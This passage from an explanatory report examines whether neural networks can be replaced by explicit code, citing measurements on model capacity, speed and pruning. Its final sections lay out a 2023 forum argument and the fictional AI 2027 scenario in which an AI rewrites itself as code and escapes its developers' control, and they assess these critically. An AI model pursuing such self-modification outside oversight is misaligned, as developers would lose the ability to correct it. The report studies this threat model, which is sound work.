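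Meaning is the largest item and the hardest to estimate. One of the paper's methods represents each meaning as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar words lie close together. At first, the learner knows only roughly where words tend to lie. Halving the uncertainty along one dimension takes one bit, so doing that along 300 dimensions takes 300 bits, which is the average in the table.

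Another method assumes that the learner already has 40,000 concepts and only needs to match them with 40,000 words. There are 40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1 ways to match them, and choosing one takes about 554,000 bits, or 14 bits a word. The estimate for meaning therefore changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on what the learner is assumed to know beforehand.

*How much information is in a language?*, a commentary on the estimate, welcomes the question but calls the estimate's assumptions unconvincing. It also notes that everything except meaning comes to less than 62 kilobytes. Mollica and Piantadosi describe their figures as rough, according to The Psychologist, and conclude that if people are born with any knowledge specific to language, it probably helps them learn meanings, since grammar requires so much less information.

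The 88-byte figure for syntax is probably far too low for a usable grammar. Choosing the right grouping for a fixed list of sentences is much easier than stating rules that work for new ones, and no one has written an English parser that short. But even a grammar 1,000 times longer would take up only 88 kilobytes, which is still much less than the estimate for word meaning.

The 300 bits for a word such as "cat" are also incomplete, since they specify where the word lies in a space of meanings but not how to get from a photograph to a point in that space. Opus's table for CIFAR-10 has the same limitation. It links features to the word "cat" in few bits, but a trained network has to supply the features first.

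### Cyc

You can know what "balloon" means without knowing that balloons drift away if you let go of them. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write down such common knowledge by hand. He hoped that Cyc could learn the rest by reading once it had enough.

Cyc's staff wrote each piece of knowledge in a formal language based on logic. Given "every tree is a plant" and "plants eventually die", Cyc can infer that trees eventually die. Many rules need exceptions or hold only in some contexts. For example, vampires exist in fiction but not in medicine. Cyc therefore sorts its statements into thousands of contexts, which may contradict one another.

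In 1986 Lenat estimated that writing down common-sense knowledge would take at least 250,000 rules. By 2017 his project, Cyc, had about 24.5 million rules and other statements, using 1.5 million terms. The work had taken well over 1,000 person-years. A general logical procedure was too slow at searching the rules and statements, so the developers added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

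Companies, hospitals and government agencies have used Cyc for specific tasks, such as finding patients eligible for a medical study. But it never became able to learn most things by reading, and language models trained on text have overtaken it as a general source of answers. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could still check the reasoning of language models, because it can show each step behind an answer.

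Cyc's size gives a rough idea of how much space explicit knowledge takes. Choosing one of its 1.5 million terms takes about 20.5 bits. If an average statement contains five terms, its 24.5 million statements take about 2.5 billion bits, or 300 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. The main obstacles were the labour of writing the statements and the difficulty of knowing which ones were missing.

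Language models have removed much of the labour. Ok and Lee asked Opus to design a system for answering multiple-choice science questions, using only ten examples and no training. Opus wrote 4,288 short facts and a fixed procedure for looking them up, for $29. When the question is which adaptation helps a bird fly, the procedure finds the fact that hollow bones make birds light and picks "hollow bones". The system answered 50.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Four rounds of revision raised this to 54.4 per cent.

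A small language model with 752 million weights, pretrained on text and then trained on similar questions, scored 82.1 per cent. The table of facts also did little better than guessing on MMLU, a broader and more advanced set of questions. The table retrieves facts but does not chain them, so its failures come from weak reasoning as well as missing knowledge.

The 4,288 facts were a small part of the system. Opus also had to assign more than 361,000 words to about 3,400 concepts, so that "larger" and "bigger" would match. Words took up most of the space, as in Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate.

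### Bits per weight

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how large a network has to be to hold a given set of facts. They invented people, chose each person's details at random and trained language models on biographies of them. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how many bits a model had to store.

Each person had a gender, a date of birth, a city of birth, a university, a subject and an employer. With the number of options the researchers allowed for each, that makes

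log₂(2 × 12 × 28 × 200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) = 47.6 bits,

where 12 × 28 × 200 covers the month, day and year of birth. Models that had seen each fact about 1,000 times in training stored roughly two bits per weight. After only 100 exposures they stored about one. Rounding the weights to eight bits each made no difference, but rounding them to four bits cut the capacity by more than half.

For ten million such people, the details come to 476 million bits, or about 60 megabytes. A model that holds two bits of information per weight would need about 238 million weights to store them. If each weight takes up eight bits, the model is 238 megabytes, about four times the size of a plain table.

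John Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much of the data the models could reproduce. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the capacity only slightly. Reciting a string is simpler than answering a question about a fact learned from many differently worded texts, which may explain part of the gap. At 3.6 bits per weight, the biographies would need about 132 million weights.

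These measurements imply a limit on how much space anyone could save by moving facts from a network into code. Almost all random tables are incompressible, so no program could hold these biographies in much less than 60 megabytes. A program would therefore be about four times smaller than an efficient network, compared with 10,000 times smaller for modular addition. Real facts are less random than invented ones, so a good description of them can be shorter. For example, people often work near where they were born. But most birthdays and place names can't be derived from a rule, so a program would still have to store them.

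The limit applies only to weights that are full of facts. It says nothing about how compactly the network's other abilities could be written.

### Large but explicit

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a stronger conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but in the long run general methods that used more computing to search and learn did better. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things such as space, objects and symmetries. Instead, they should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity.

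ImageNet and Cyc both fit this history, but the history mostly shows which way of building a system won. A system that had to be learned may still have a short description afterwards. The curve detectors, for example, were learned in training, and a symmetry made it possible to write them as a small program. Vision networks have usually had a symmetry built in, since they apply the same weights at every position in the image.

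Sutton's argument is more convincing for facts and word meanings, where the estimates run to megabytes or more. But a large body of knowledge can still be explicit. Anyone can read an entry in a long telephone directory and correct it without changing the rest. In Ok and Lee's table, which works the same way, deleting a fact changed about one answer in 3,530 on average. When Opus wrote similar facts into two small transformers, deleting a fact changed about five answers in the first and more than 1,300 in the second, where a single change altered nearly all the weights.

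To store knowledge explicitly, a writer must be able to say what each entry means. "Hollow bones make birds light" is easy to name, check and file. Ok and Lee suggest that Opus failed on raw photographs because the weight on a single pixel has no meaning a writer could name.

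## Engineering measurements: how much smaller or faster code makes a network

### Amdahl's law

Replacing part of a network with code speeds up that part and leaves the rest as slow as before. The overall gain therefore depends on how much of the running time the part used to take. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain as

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of the work replaced, measured by the time it took, and s is how many times faster the replacement runs.

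Suppose one part of a network takes half the running time, and the code that replaces it is ten times as fast. The rest of the network still takes 50% of the original time and the code takes 5%, so the whole job takes 55% and runs about 1.82 times as fast.

| Share of the work replaced (f) | Speed-up if the code is ten times faster | Speed-up if the code takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
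| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

Code can make a network ten times faster only if it replaces parts that take up at least nine-tenths of the running time. Replacements in language models have so far covered much less. For example, the attention programs that Hayes and colleagues put into a quarter of GPT-2's heads replace less than 3 per cent of its weights. If those weights take up 3 per cent of the running time, even programs that ran instantly would make the model only about 3 per cent faster.

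### Formulas in place of layers

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) measured the gain directly. It used the formula-search program PySR to replace layers of neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 28 such layers.

Each layer turns 1,536 numbers per token into another 1,536, which is far too many variables for a formula search. The researchers therefore first simplified the layers with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept only 32 directions for a layer's input and eight for its output, so PySR had to find eight formulas in 32 variables. An original layer has about 41 million weights, while its replacement has the eight formulas plus about 61,000 numbers for compressing and expanding the data.

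The researchers started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage, and measured perplexity (where lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Tokens per second | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unchanged | 4,719 | 10.79 |
| Four layers replaced by formulas | 5,181 | 13.34 |
| Same four layers deleted | about 5,200 | 14.61 |
| Five layers replaced by formulas | 5,302 | 14.21 |
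| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 6,048 | 14.21 |

With four layers replaced by formulas, the model ran 9.8 per cent faster and used 10.7 per cent less memory. Deleting the same layers made it 10.3 per cent faster. A deleted layer takes no time to run, so Amdahl's law implies that the four layers had taken up about 9 per cent of the running time and that the formulas ran roughly 20 times as fast as the layers they replaced. Faster formulas could have added at most half a percentage point to the speedup.

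By the same calculation, all 28 layers take up about 65 per cent of the running time. If their replacements took no time to run, the model would be just under three times as fast. But some layers are much harder to replace than others. Replacing only the second layer raised perplexity by almost 2,000.

Most of the damage in the four-layer version came from the compression. When Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original layers in between, perplexity rose by 2.96, slightly more than the 2.55 with formulas. The formulas therefore described well what remained after compression, but the compression had discarded information the model needed. Replacing the layers with formulas still did less damage than deleting them, so the formulas captured some of what the layers do.

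Tan and colleagues' figures support their claim that the hybrids are among the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy for models of this size, but only when up to four layers are replaced. With five layers replaced, the hybrid has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary smaller model that runs 14 per cent faster. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who wanted that much extra speed could probably get it by choosing a smaller model.

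Formulas did much better where the network had learned something that a short law describes. Tan and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system defined by three short equations, and replaced the network's central part with formulas. Over 200 new starting points, the formulas made much smaller errors on average than the original network.

### Calculators inside a language model

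A language model can use exact code by calling a tool. It writes out a calculation, a separate program runs it, and the result comes back as text. Several researchers have instead built the exact code into the model, so it doesn't have to wait for a separate program.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, inserted a calculator after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained part reads the digits and the operation from the model's activations, fixed code does the calculation on the graphics chip, and another trained part feeds the result back into the model. The module has 17 million weights, about 0.2 per cent of the model's total. With it, the model solved 99 per cent of the problems in a standard arithmetic test, compared with 70 per cent when it was instead fine-tuned with an equal number of extra weights. On multiplication, the scores were 99 and 22 per cent. The module handles numbers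 only up to a fixed length.

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write new attention heads and neurons directly into two small language models, without training them. Claude could run the models only on numbers of up to six digits, but the altered models scored 100.0 per cent on multiplying numbers of 13 to 20 digits. One version needed 100 new attention heads and 6,252 new neurons to multiply, which Python does with `a * b`.

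The same method produced the best evidence so far that exact code can make up for a model's smaller size. The agent wrote modules for six reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test, such as tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. With these modules, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the score of about 35 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model nearly five times its size. But all six tasks can be solved by short programs, and the modules switch on only when the input contains the test's fixed wording. Scores on the other 18 tasks did not change.

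Amdahl's law has a counterpart for accuracy, in that perfect arithmetic removes only the errors that arithmetic causes. When Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect external calculator for GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, the model's score rose from 23.5 to 32.0 per cent. About nine-tenths of its original wrong answers therefore had some other cause, such as choosing the wrong calculation.

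### Computers inside a language model

Other researchers have tried to build a whole computer into a transformer. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues chose weights that make a transformer carry out a simple set of machine instructions when its output feeds back into its input. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, still described this kind of work as limited in program size and range of operations.

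Two months later, the company Percepta reported running much longer programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that takes C programs as input and executes them correctly for millions of steps. It outputs each step as tokens, and a new way of looking up earlier tokens keeps it from slowing much as the record grows. A forum discussion of the work, *executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference*, reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The same processor could run the C program directly at billions of instructions a second, roughly 100,000 times as fast.

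*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists later projects that put processors and a file system into Qwen models, and adds a method for embedding one trained network inside another. It tests whether the embedded network works but doesn't check whether it uses less computation than an external tool. A built-in computer may be useful for keeping a calculation inside the model, but nobody has shown that it saves computation.

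### Why shorter code can run slower

All these built-in programs also make the model larger, because they add new parts without removing old ones. Even a tiny addition can slow the model down a lot. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, put exact circuits for six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication into two models with three to four billion weights. In IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, the share of correct answers rose from 16 to 97 per cent. The circuits increased the number of arithmetic operations by only 0.04 per cent, but the model took 55 per cent longer to process a 512-token input on an A100, a widely used AI chip, and 36 per cent longer for a 2,048-token input.

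The mismatch arises because such chips multiply matrices much faster than they do other arithmetic. An A100's matrix circuits can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs at about 19.5 trillion. Code that can't use the matrix circuits therefore has to do the same job in about a sixteenth as many operations to be as fast.

Branching makes the problem worse. The chip runs its calculations in groups of 32, and all 32 normally carry out the same instruction at once. If an `if` statement sends some of them one way and the rest another, the group has to run both branches, one after the other. Each step also takes a fixed amount of time to start and to move data in and out of memory. That overhead hardly matters when the step is a huge matrix multiplication, but it can take up most of a small circuit's running time.

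Sah also tried putting the circuits into larger matrices padded with zeros, which suit the hardware better. This doubled the number of operations, and reading 512 tokens took 99 milliseconds, compared with 53 for the separate circuits and 34 for the original model. Chips also gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix, which is one reason the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained need so much more computing than ordinary ones.

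An ordinary processor handles branching code well, but sending data to it in the middle of a calculation leaves the AI chip idle. Code saves the most when it does a whole task, because the network then doesn't have to run at all. The game-playing programs in *AutoHarness* cost almost nothing to run for this reason. Once the language model had finished writing them, the fraction of the work moved to code (f in Amdahl's law) was close to 1.

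### Methods that need no understanding

Engineers have other ways to make networks smaller or faster, and none requires knowing what the network computes. One is pruning, or removing weights, neurons or attention heads that seem to matter little. Removing whole neurons or heads leaves smaller matrices without scattered zeros, which chips can process efficiently.

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaMA-7B ran 1.36 times as fast on a consumer graphics card after losing 20 per cent of its prunable parts, and 2.20 times as fast after losing half. Amdahl's law would give slightly smaller gains, 1.25 and 2, if running time fell in proportion to the parts removed. The difference is probably because a smaller model leaves more memory free, so the card can handle more requests at once. The gains were smaller on a B200, a data-centre chip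 with much more memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, ran 1.51 times as fast there with 60 per cent pruned. Accuracy falls at the higher levels of pruning.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Sah tested it on Granite with the added circuits included. With eight bits per weight instead of 16, the model took up about half as much disk space, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 75.5 to 75.0 per cent. With four bits, the score fell to 65.0 per cent. Both versions read text more slowly than the 16-bit version, probably because the chip had to convert the weights back before multiplying. Quantisation usually speeds up a model more when it is writing, because the chip then has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token.

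Another method is distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, with 671 billion weights, and used examples generated with it to train a model with 32 billion. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The smaller model needs about a twentieth of the memory, but the two do a similar amount of computation per token because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights each time.

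The tests used different models, chips and measures of accuracy, so their results can't be ranked exactly. But these methods save much more than the 10 per cent in speed and memory that Tan and colleagues got from formulas. These savings have probably contributed to the yearly fall in the cost of AI, which the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 at about 13-fold for a given benchmark score. Formulas could still add to the savings, because engineers can quantise the part of the network that formulas don't replace.

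### Cutting out one skill

Replacing a skill with code saves computing only if someone can also remove the part of the network that performed it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied the related problem of how to keep one skill and remove the rest.

The researchers took small networks that had learned two families of parity puzzles and removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. In some networks, this destroyed the ability to solve the other family. In others, the two skills were entangled, and a little retraining restored some of the unwanted skill even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could. The outcome depended on each network's random initial weights. Nothing in training keeps skills separate, and a network that represents more features than it has neurons has to spread each feature over many neurons.

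The researchers then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a model that only predicts Python code. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that task and removed the least important ones. Performance fell quickly but recovered after some further training on Python. Removing neurons at random and then retraining worked about as well. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, the targeted method should have done better.

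Extra training that penalises the use of each neuron can help separate skills. In the puzzle networks, it concentrated the wanted skill in a few neurons, and the other skill could not be recovered afterwards. In Llama, it made pruning less harmful but slightly reduced accuracy. Michaud and colleagues note that their pruning method was simple, and a better one might find structure that theirs missed.

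For the same amount of training data, pruning a general model still gave a better small Python model than distillation or training from scratch. In a second comparison, the task was to recognise handwritten even digits, and the starting network had 2,400 neurons. Only pruning could consistently reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons. Most of a network can therefore be unnecessary for a narrow task, even when the task is not clearly confined to one part of the network.

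Training a narrow network from the start can also fail. In one experiment, networks had to work out whether 16 particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. None learned the task from those puzzles alone, even after two billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included easier puzzles on four bits at a time. The experiment shows that a network may need to learn skills that are no use in the final product. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, though, and many narrow systems learn well from narrow data.

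### Faster exact algorithms

AI can also improve functions that people wrote as code long ago. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, using a proof found by an internal Anthropic model.

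The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1 per cent, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Marr used the Fourier transform as an example of a problem with one definition and several algorithms. The standard fast method takes about n log n operations for n values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that about n√log n operations are enough, and that no method of the usual kind can use fewer. For a million values, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the improvement could be more than fourfold. But these formulas leave out constant factors, which may be very large, and the number of operations is a poor guide to speed on a chip.

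Neither problem takes up much of a language model's running time, so even a large practical improvement would hardly affect the speed of AI. Most of the running time is spent on matrix multiplication. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one of the routines used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut training time by 1 per cent, so by Amdahl's law the routine had accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total.

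## The argument that AI systems could rewrite themselves as code

Replacing layers with formulas has so far made a language model about 10 per cent faster. Some people expect far larger gains once AI systems become better than people at reverse-engineering neural networks, because such systems could also reverse-engineer themselves.

### The 2023 argument

A forum user called RicG made this case in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), soon after OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain what neurons in the older GPT-2 do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that outperforms people in most fields. The argument has four steps:

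1. An AGI becomes good enough at interpretability to work out which algorithms its own network carries out.
2. It writes those algorithms as code and puts the code in place of all or part of the network.
3. Code is easier to understand and change than weights, so the AGI can improve itself by editing code, without the cost of training a new network.
4. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, so its abilities grow rapidly.

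RicG concluded that a shortage of chips or training data would not limit an AI system that could rewrite itself as code, since it would need only its weights and "pen and paper". Its developers would probably lose control of it.

The post lists the assumptions behind this conclusion. Five of them concern whether the rewriting would work:

- It is possible to turn a trained network into algorithms.
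- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- The extracted algorithms run efficiently enough on available hardware.
- Improvements to the algorithms can feed on one another, so that each leads to more than one further improvement.
- Intelligence can go far beyond what trained networks alone can reach.

The other three assumptions concern safety. RicG assumed that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, that taking one AI apart may teach people little about making AI safe, and that powerful AI will be widespread before anyone has solved either problem. The post allows for some parts of the network, such as one that handles aesthetic taste, to stay as they are while code replaces the rest.

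RicG called the hardware assumption perhaps his "shakiest", because chips already multiply matrices very efficiently. Later measurements support his doubt. Sah added exact arithmetic circuits to a language model, and they made it much slower at reading text even though they needed hardly any extra operations. People also disagree about how much further software can improve. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expected software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before progress would need new hardware, and thought the scenario to worry about was roughly 100-fold over six to 12 months. Some stories of runaway AI assume a 10,000-fold improvement within days.

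RicG's main evidence that networks can be rewritten as code was a network that adds modulo 113, which one line of Python can replace. He also argued that a network is only a large mathematical function, so it could be written as a formula, perhaps a polynomial with the smallest terms left out. That is true, but the formula may be longer than the network. A layer of the Qwen model that Tan and colleagues studied takes in 1,536 numbers. A full third-degree polynomial in that many variables has about 606 million coefficients for each output, while the layer produces all 1,536 outputs with only 41 million weights. The polynomial would be shorter only if almost all its terms were negligible, and nobody has shown that they are.

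One commenter doubted that a network could understand itself. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so understanding one might take a larger network, and understanding that one might take a still larger network. RicG answered that networks contain circuits that an AI could study one at a time. An AI could also keep its notes in files, as human researchers do. A more serious problem is that the circuits may not separate cleanly. Michaud and colleagues found no distinct set of neurons for Python in the language model they pruned.

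### Judgement and learning

Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades working with neural networks and thinking about how they perform human cognition, gave the most detailed reply. He predicted that the frame of reasoning would have a short description but the judgements that guide it would not. He agreed that the brain does arithmetic very inefficiently, but he considered arithmetic an extreme case and thought the brain does most other things efficiently. Vision and walking are easy for people but hard to program, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

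Herd's main example was planning, which he was fairly sure people do with something like Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of steps, concentrating on the promising ones. The procedure is short, but it works well only with good estimates of how each step relates to the problem and how much reward each sequence is likely to bring. Large networks learn to make those estimates. Herd thought distilling these networks into smaller ones would reduce the computation about as much as anything could, since so much is needed mainly because the problem is hard.

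Herd also argued that turning a network into code makes it faster but takes away its ability to learn. That loss hardly matters for arithmetic, where there is nothing more to learn, but it matters a great deal for solving new problems. He therefore regarded self-rewriting as one more way for AI to improve itself, and a minor concern. He acknowledged that he had not yet justified his claims about efficiency.

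RicG replied that he meant the learned algorithm, not the learning algorithm, and that an AI would only have to replace parts of itself. He said that any tree search a network had learned in training was probably much worse than ordinary search code, so the AI could replace it with such code. He also asked how anyone could be sure that better algorithms did not exist when people had barely looked for them.

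Later evidence mostly supports Herd's division. In chess programs, for example, the search code is short and a neural network scores the positions. Olympiad geometry is a partial exception, because a few rules could make a judgement that had seemed to need a network.

RicG's reply makes his argument easier to defend but weakens its conclusion. Suppose the networks that make the estimates take up 90 per cent of the running time. By Amdahl's law, replacing everything else with code would make the system at most 11 per cent faster, and improving the estimates would still require training. Better search code can make a system more capable as well as faster, but an AI can write a search program and use it as a tool without understanding its own network, and coding agents already write such programs.

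Herd's point about learning is less convincing. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so code would be no worse in that respect. An AI that can write code can also revise it. The language model that wrote Atari programs improved them after each game.

### From Agent-4 to Agent-5

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives a more detailed version of the argument. In the story, this kind of interpretability is too hard for an AI called Agent-3, but its successor, Agent-4, comes to understand its own network in November 2027. Agent-4 untangles its circuits and turns itself into Agent-5, which is "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program". The new code is readable but "very long and arcane". The story therefore requires most abilities to have descriptions that a very capable AI can understand and improve,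 but those descriptions don't have to be short.

Agent-4 rewrites itself as code in four steps. It first runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks and uses them to build theories of how networks learn. These theories have to explain phenomena such as grokking and superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. Human researchers have made a good start. They know how small networks add numbers by representing them as points on circles, and the MIPS method turned about half of the networks it was given into working Python. But all the MIPS tasks already had short programs, and researchers still only partly understand the network that plays Sokoban.

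Agent-4 then looks for understandable and more efficient algorithms that recognise images or predict text as well as GPT-2. Nobody has come close to this. The digit-reading networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote without seeing any images did far worse than a trained network of the same size. For GPT-2, researchers have programs that predict which tokens many of the attention heads attend to, but not what the heads copy or what the layers of neurons do. These were small efforts compared with the research that Agent-4 could carry out. Even so, the evidence is weakest for this step, where the argument moves from tasks with known programs to tasks without them.

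The third step is to find out which methods still work on large networks, and the results are mixed. Anthropic's features explain only a minority of prompts well, and OpenAI's readable sparse models need far more computing than ordinary ones. But a language model wrote programs for attention heads very cheaply. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to help interpretability more than it helps most other research, because interpretability depends more on thinking and less on computing power.

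Finally, Agent-4 uses the methods that scale to identify the important circuitry in its own network. To gain speed, it would also have to remove that circuitry and write a replacement that runs efficiently on the chip. In the Qwen experiment, replacing four layers with formulas made the model no faster than deleting the layers did.

*AI 2027* gives two reasons why all this would make an AI more capable. One is that gradient descent improves a network through small changes, so it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be much better. Evolution has the same limitation, which has left people with flawed eyes and brains whose size is limited by the birth canal. RicG similarly argued that steel bones would be stronger, but that no series of small, useful changes leads from bone to steel.

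Training can get stuck in this way on parity. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained only on 16-bit parity puzzles never learned to solve them, although one line of Python can. People can write that line without taking a network apart, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have also found better programs without examining any weights. An AI could therefore get past some of these failures without understanding itself.

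The other reason is that language models often learn many narrow rules where a general procedure would do better. An AI that understood its network could build in a perfect calculator and avoid the delay of calling one as a tool. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that more complicated mental operations also have general forms. Research supports the argument for arithmetic. Language models seem to add with a mixture of partial rules, and built-in calculators have brought their arithmetic scores close to 100 per cent. The benefit outside arithmetic has been smaller. Giving one small model a perfect calculator did not fix most of its errors on word problems, and the reasoning tasks that built-in modules improved could all already be solved by short programs.

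### A mass of content or a few insights

How much an AI could gain from understanding itself depends on whether intelligence comes from a few big insights or many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since the 1990s. Yudkowsky's 1998 e-mail *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* quotes Hanson's objection to the idea that half a dozen big insights account for most progress in AI. If they did, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But programmers need years of reading and experience, which suggested to him that many small insights matter more. Yudkowsky responded with new research challenging the idea that evolution works through many tiny mutations.

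Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that building good tools takes "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

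Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop between what Engelbart's team produced and its ability to produce more was too slow. Better software did not change the brains of the people writing it. An AI that rewrote its own code would not have this limitation, but it would still need to find improvements worth making.

After debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and only a little to new architecture. If so, an AI that analyzed its own network would find mostly facts and small skills, which rewriting could not shorten much. Yudkowsky's view implies that the AI would instead find powerful general principles, which it could apply more cleanly than its network does.

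Large language models don't fully fit either view. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew nothing about the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, agrees with Yudkowsky on this point. A reader of that assessment argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. But language models do depend on vast content, as Hanson expected, although they get it from text instead of from programmers.

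### A short program that learns

A third position is that the learning program may be short even if what it learns is not. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the brain as a general-purpose computer with a learning algorithm that works for many kinds of problems. Karpathy's 200-line program is an example in AI, though it trains only a small model.

The best-known argument for a short learner in the brain comes from the size of the human genome. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits, and the genome's three billion letters come to 750 megabytes. In the 2011 debate, which *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012) quotes, Yudkowsky said that at least 90 per cent of this is junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the whole body. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing just one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 170,000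 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections and can only specify how the brain grows and learns.

Supporters of this position add that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed while the human brain was evolving, and that a collection of tricks for particular tasks would be unlikely to manage this. The brain's apparent complexity doesn't rule out a simple explanation either. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, points out that the variety of living things also looked too complicated to explain simply until people understood natural selection.

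Critics reply that much of the brain is specialised. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* describes a patient with brain damage who could describe a glove as a continuous surface with five "outpouchings" but could not recognise it. Damage elsewhere in the brain can take away the ability to produce speech or to understand it. Some wiring is specialised for one job. To locate a sound, for example, the brain uses nerve fibres of different lengths to compare when the sound reaches each ear. Learning matters too, since one patient had a neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry, and nobody is born with such a neuron. But the post argues that the wiring that makes such learning possible is probably also complicated and specialised. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that evolution filled the mind with "immensely powerful tricks,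 hacks, and heuristics".

These objections don't refute the 75-megabyte limit, but a program of that size could contain a great many tricks. It would be nearly three million times as long as the program for addition modulo 113. Yudkowsky himself guessed that the brain's design involves about 1,000 deep insights, and thought people would have to understand them before building anything like it. Engineers have since built very capable AI without that understanding, though it may work differently from a brain.

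Another objection is that the genome alone doesn't produce an intelligent adult, because a child also needs years of experience and other people to learn from. This is a good reason not to use the genome to measure what an adult knows, but the argument concerns only the learner. Children can also go beyond what they are taught. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created a new sign language together.

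A short learner would not support RicG's argument, because it would still have to be trained, whereas his AI avoids training by editing what it has already learned. A much better learning algorithm could make training require far less computation, but AI researchers are more likely to find one through the experiments on learning they already run than by studying the weights of a finished network. A commenter on RicG's post also objected that if general learners are more efficient than collections of separate modules, an AI would have little reason to turn itself into readable modules.

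### Whether to publish

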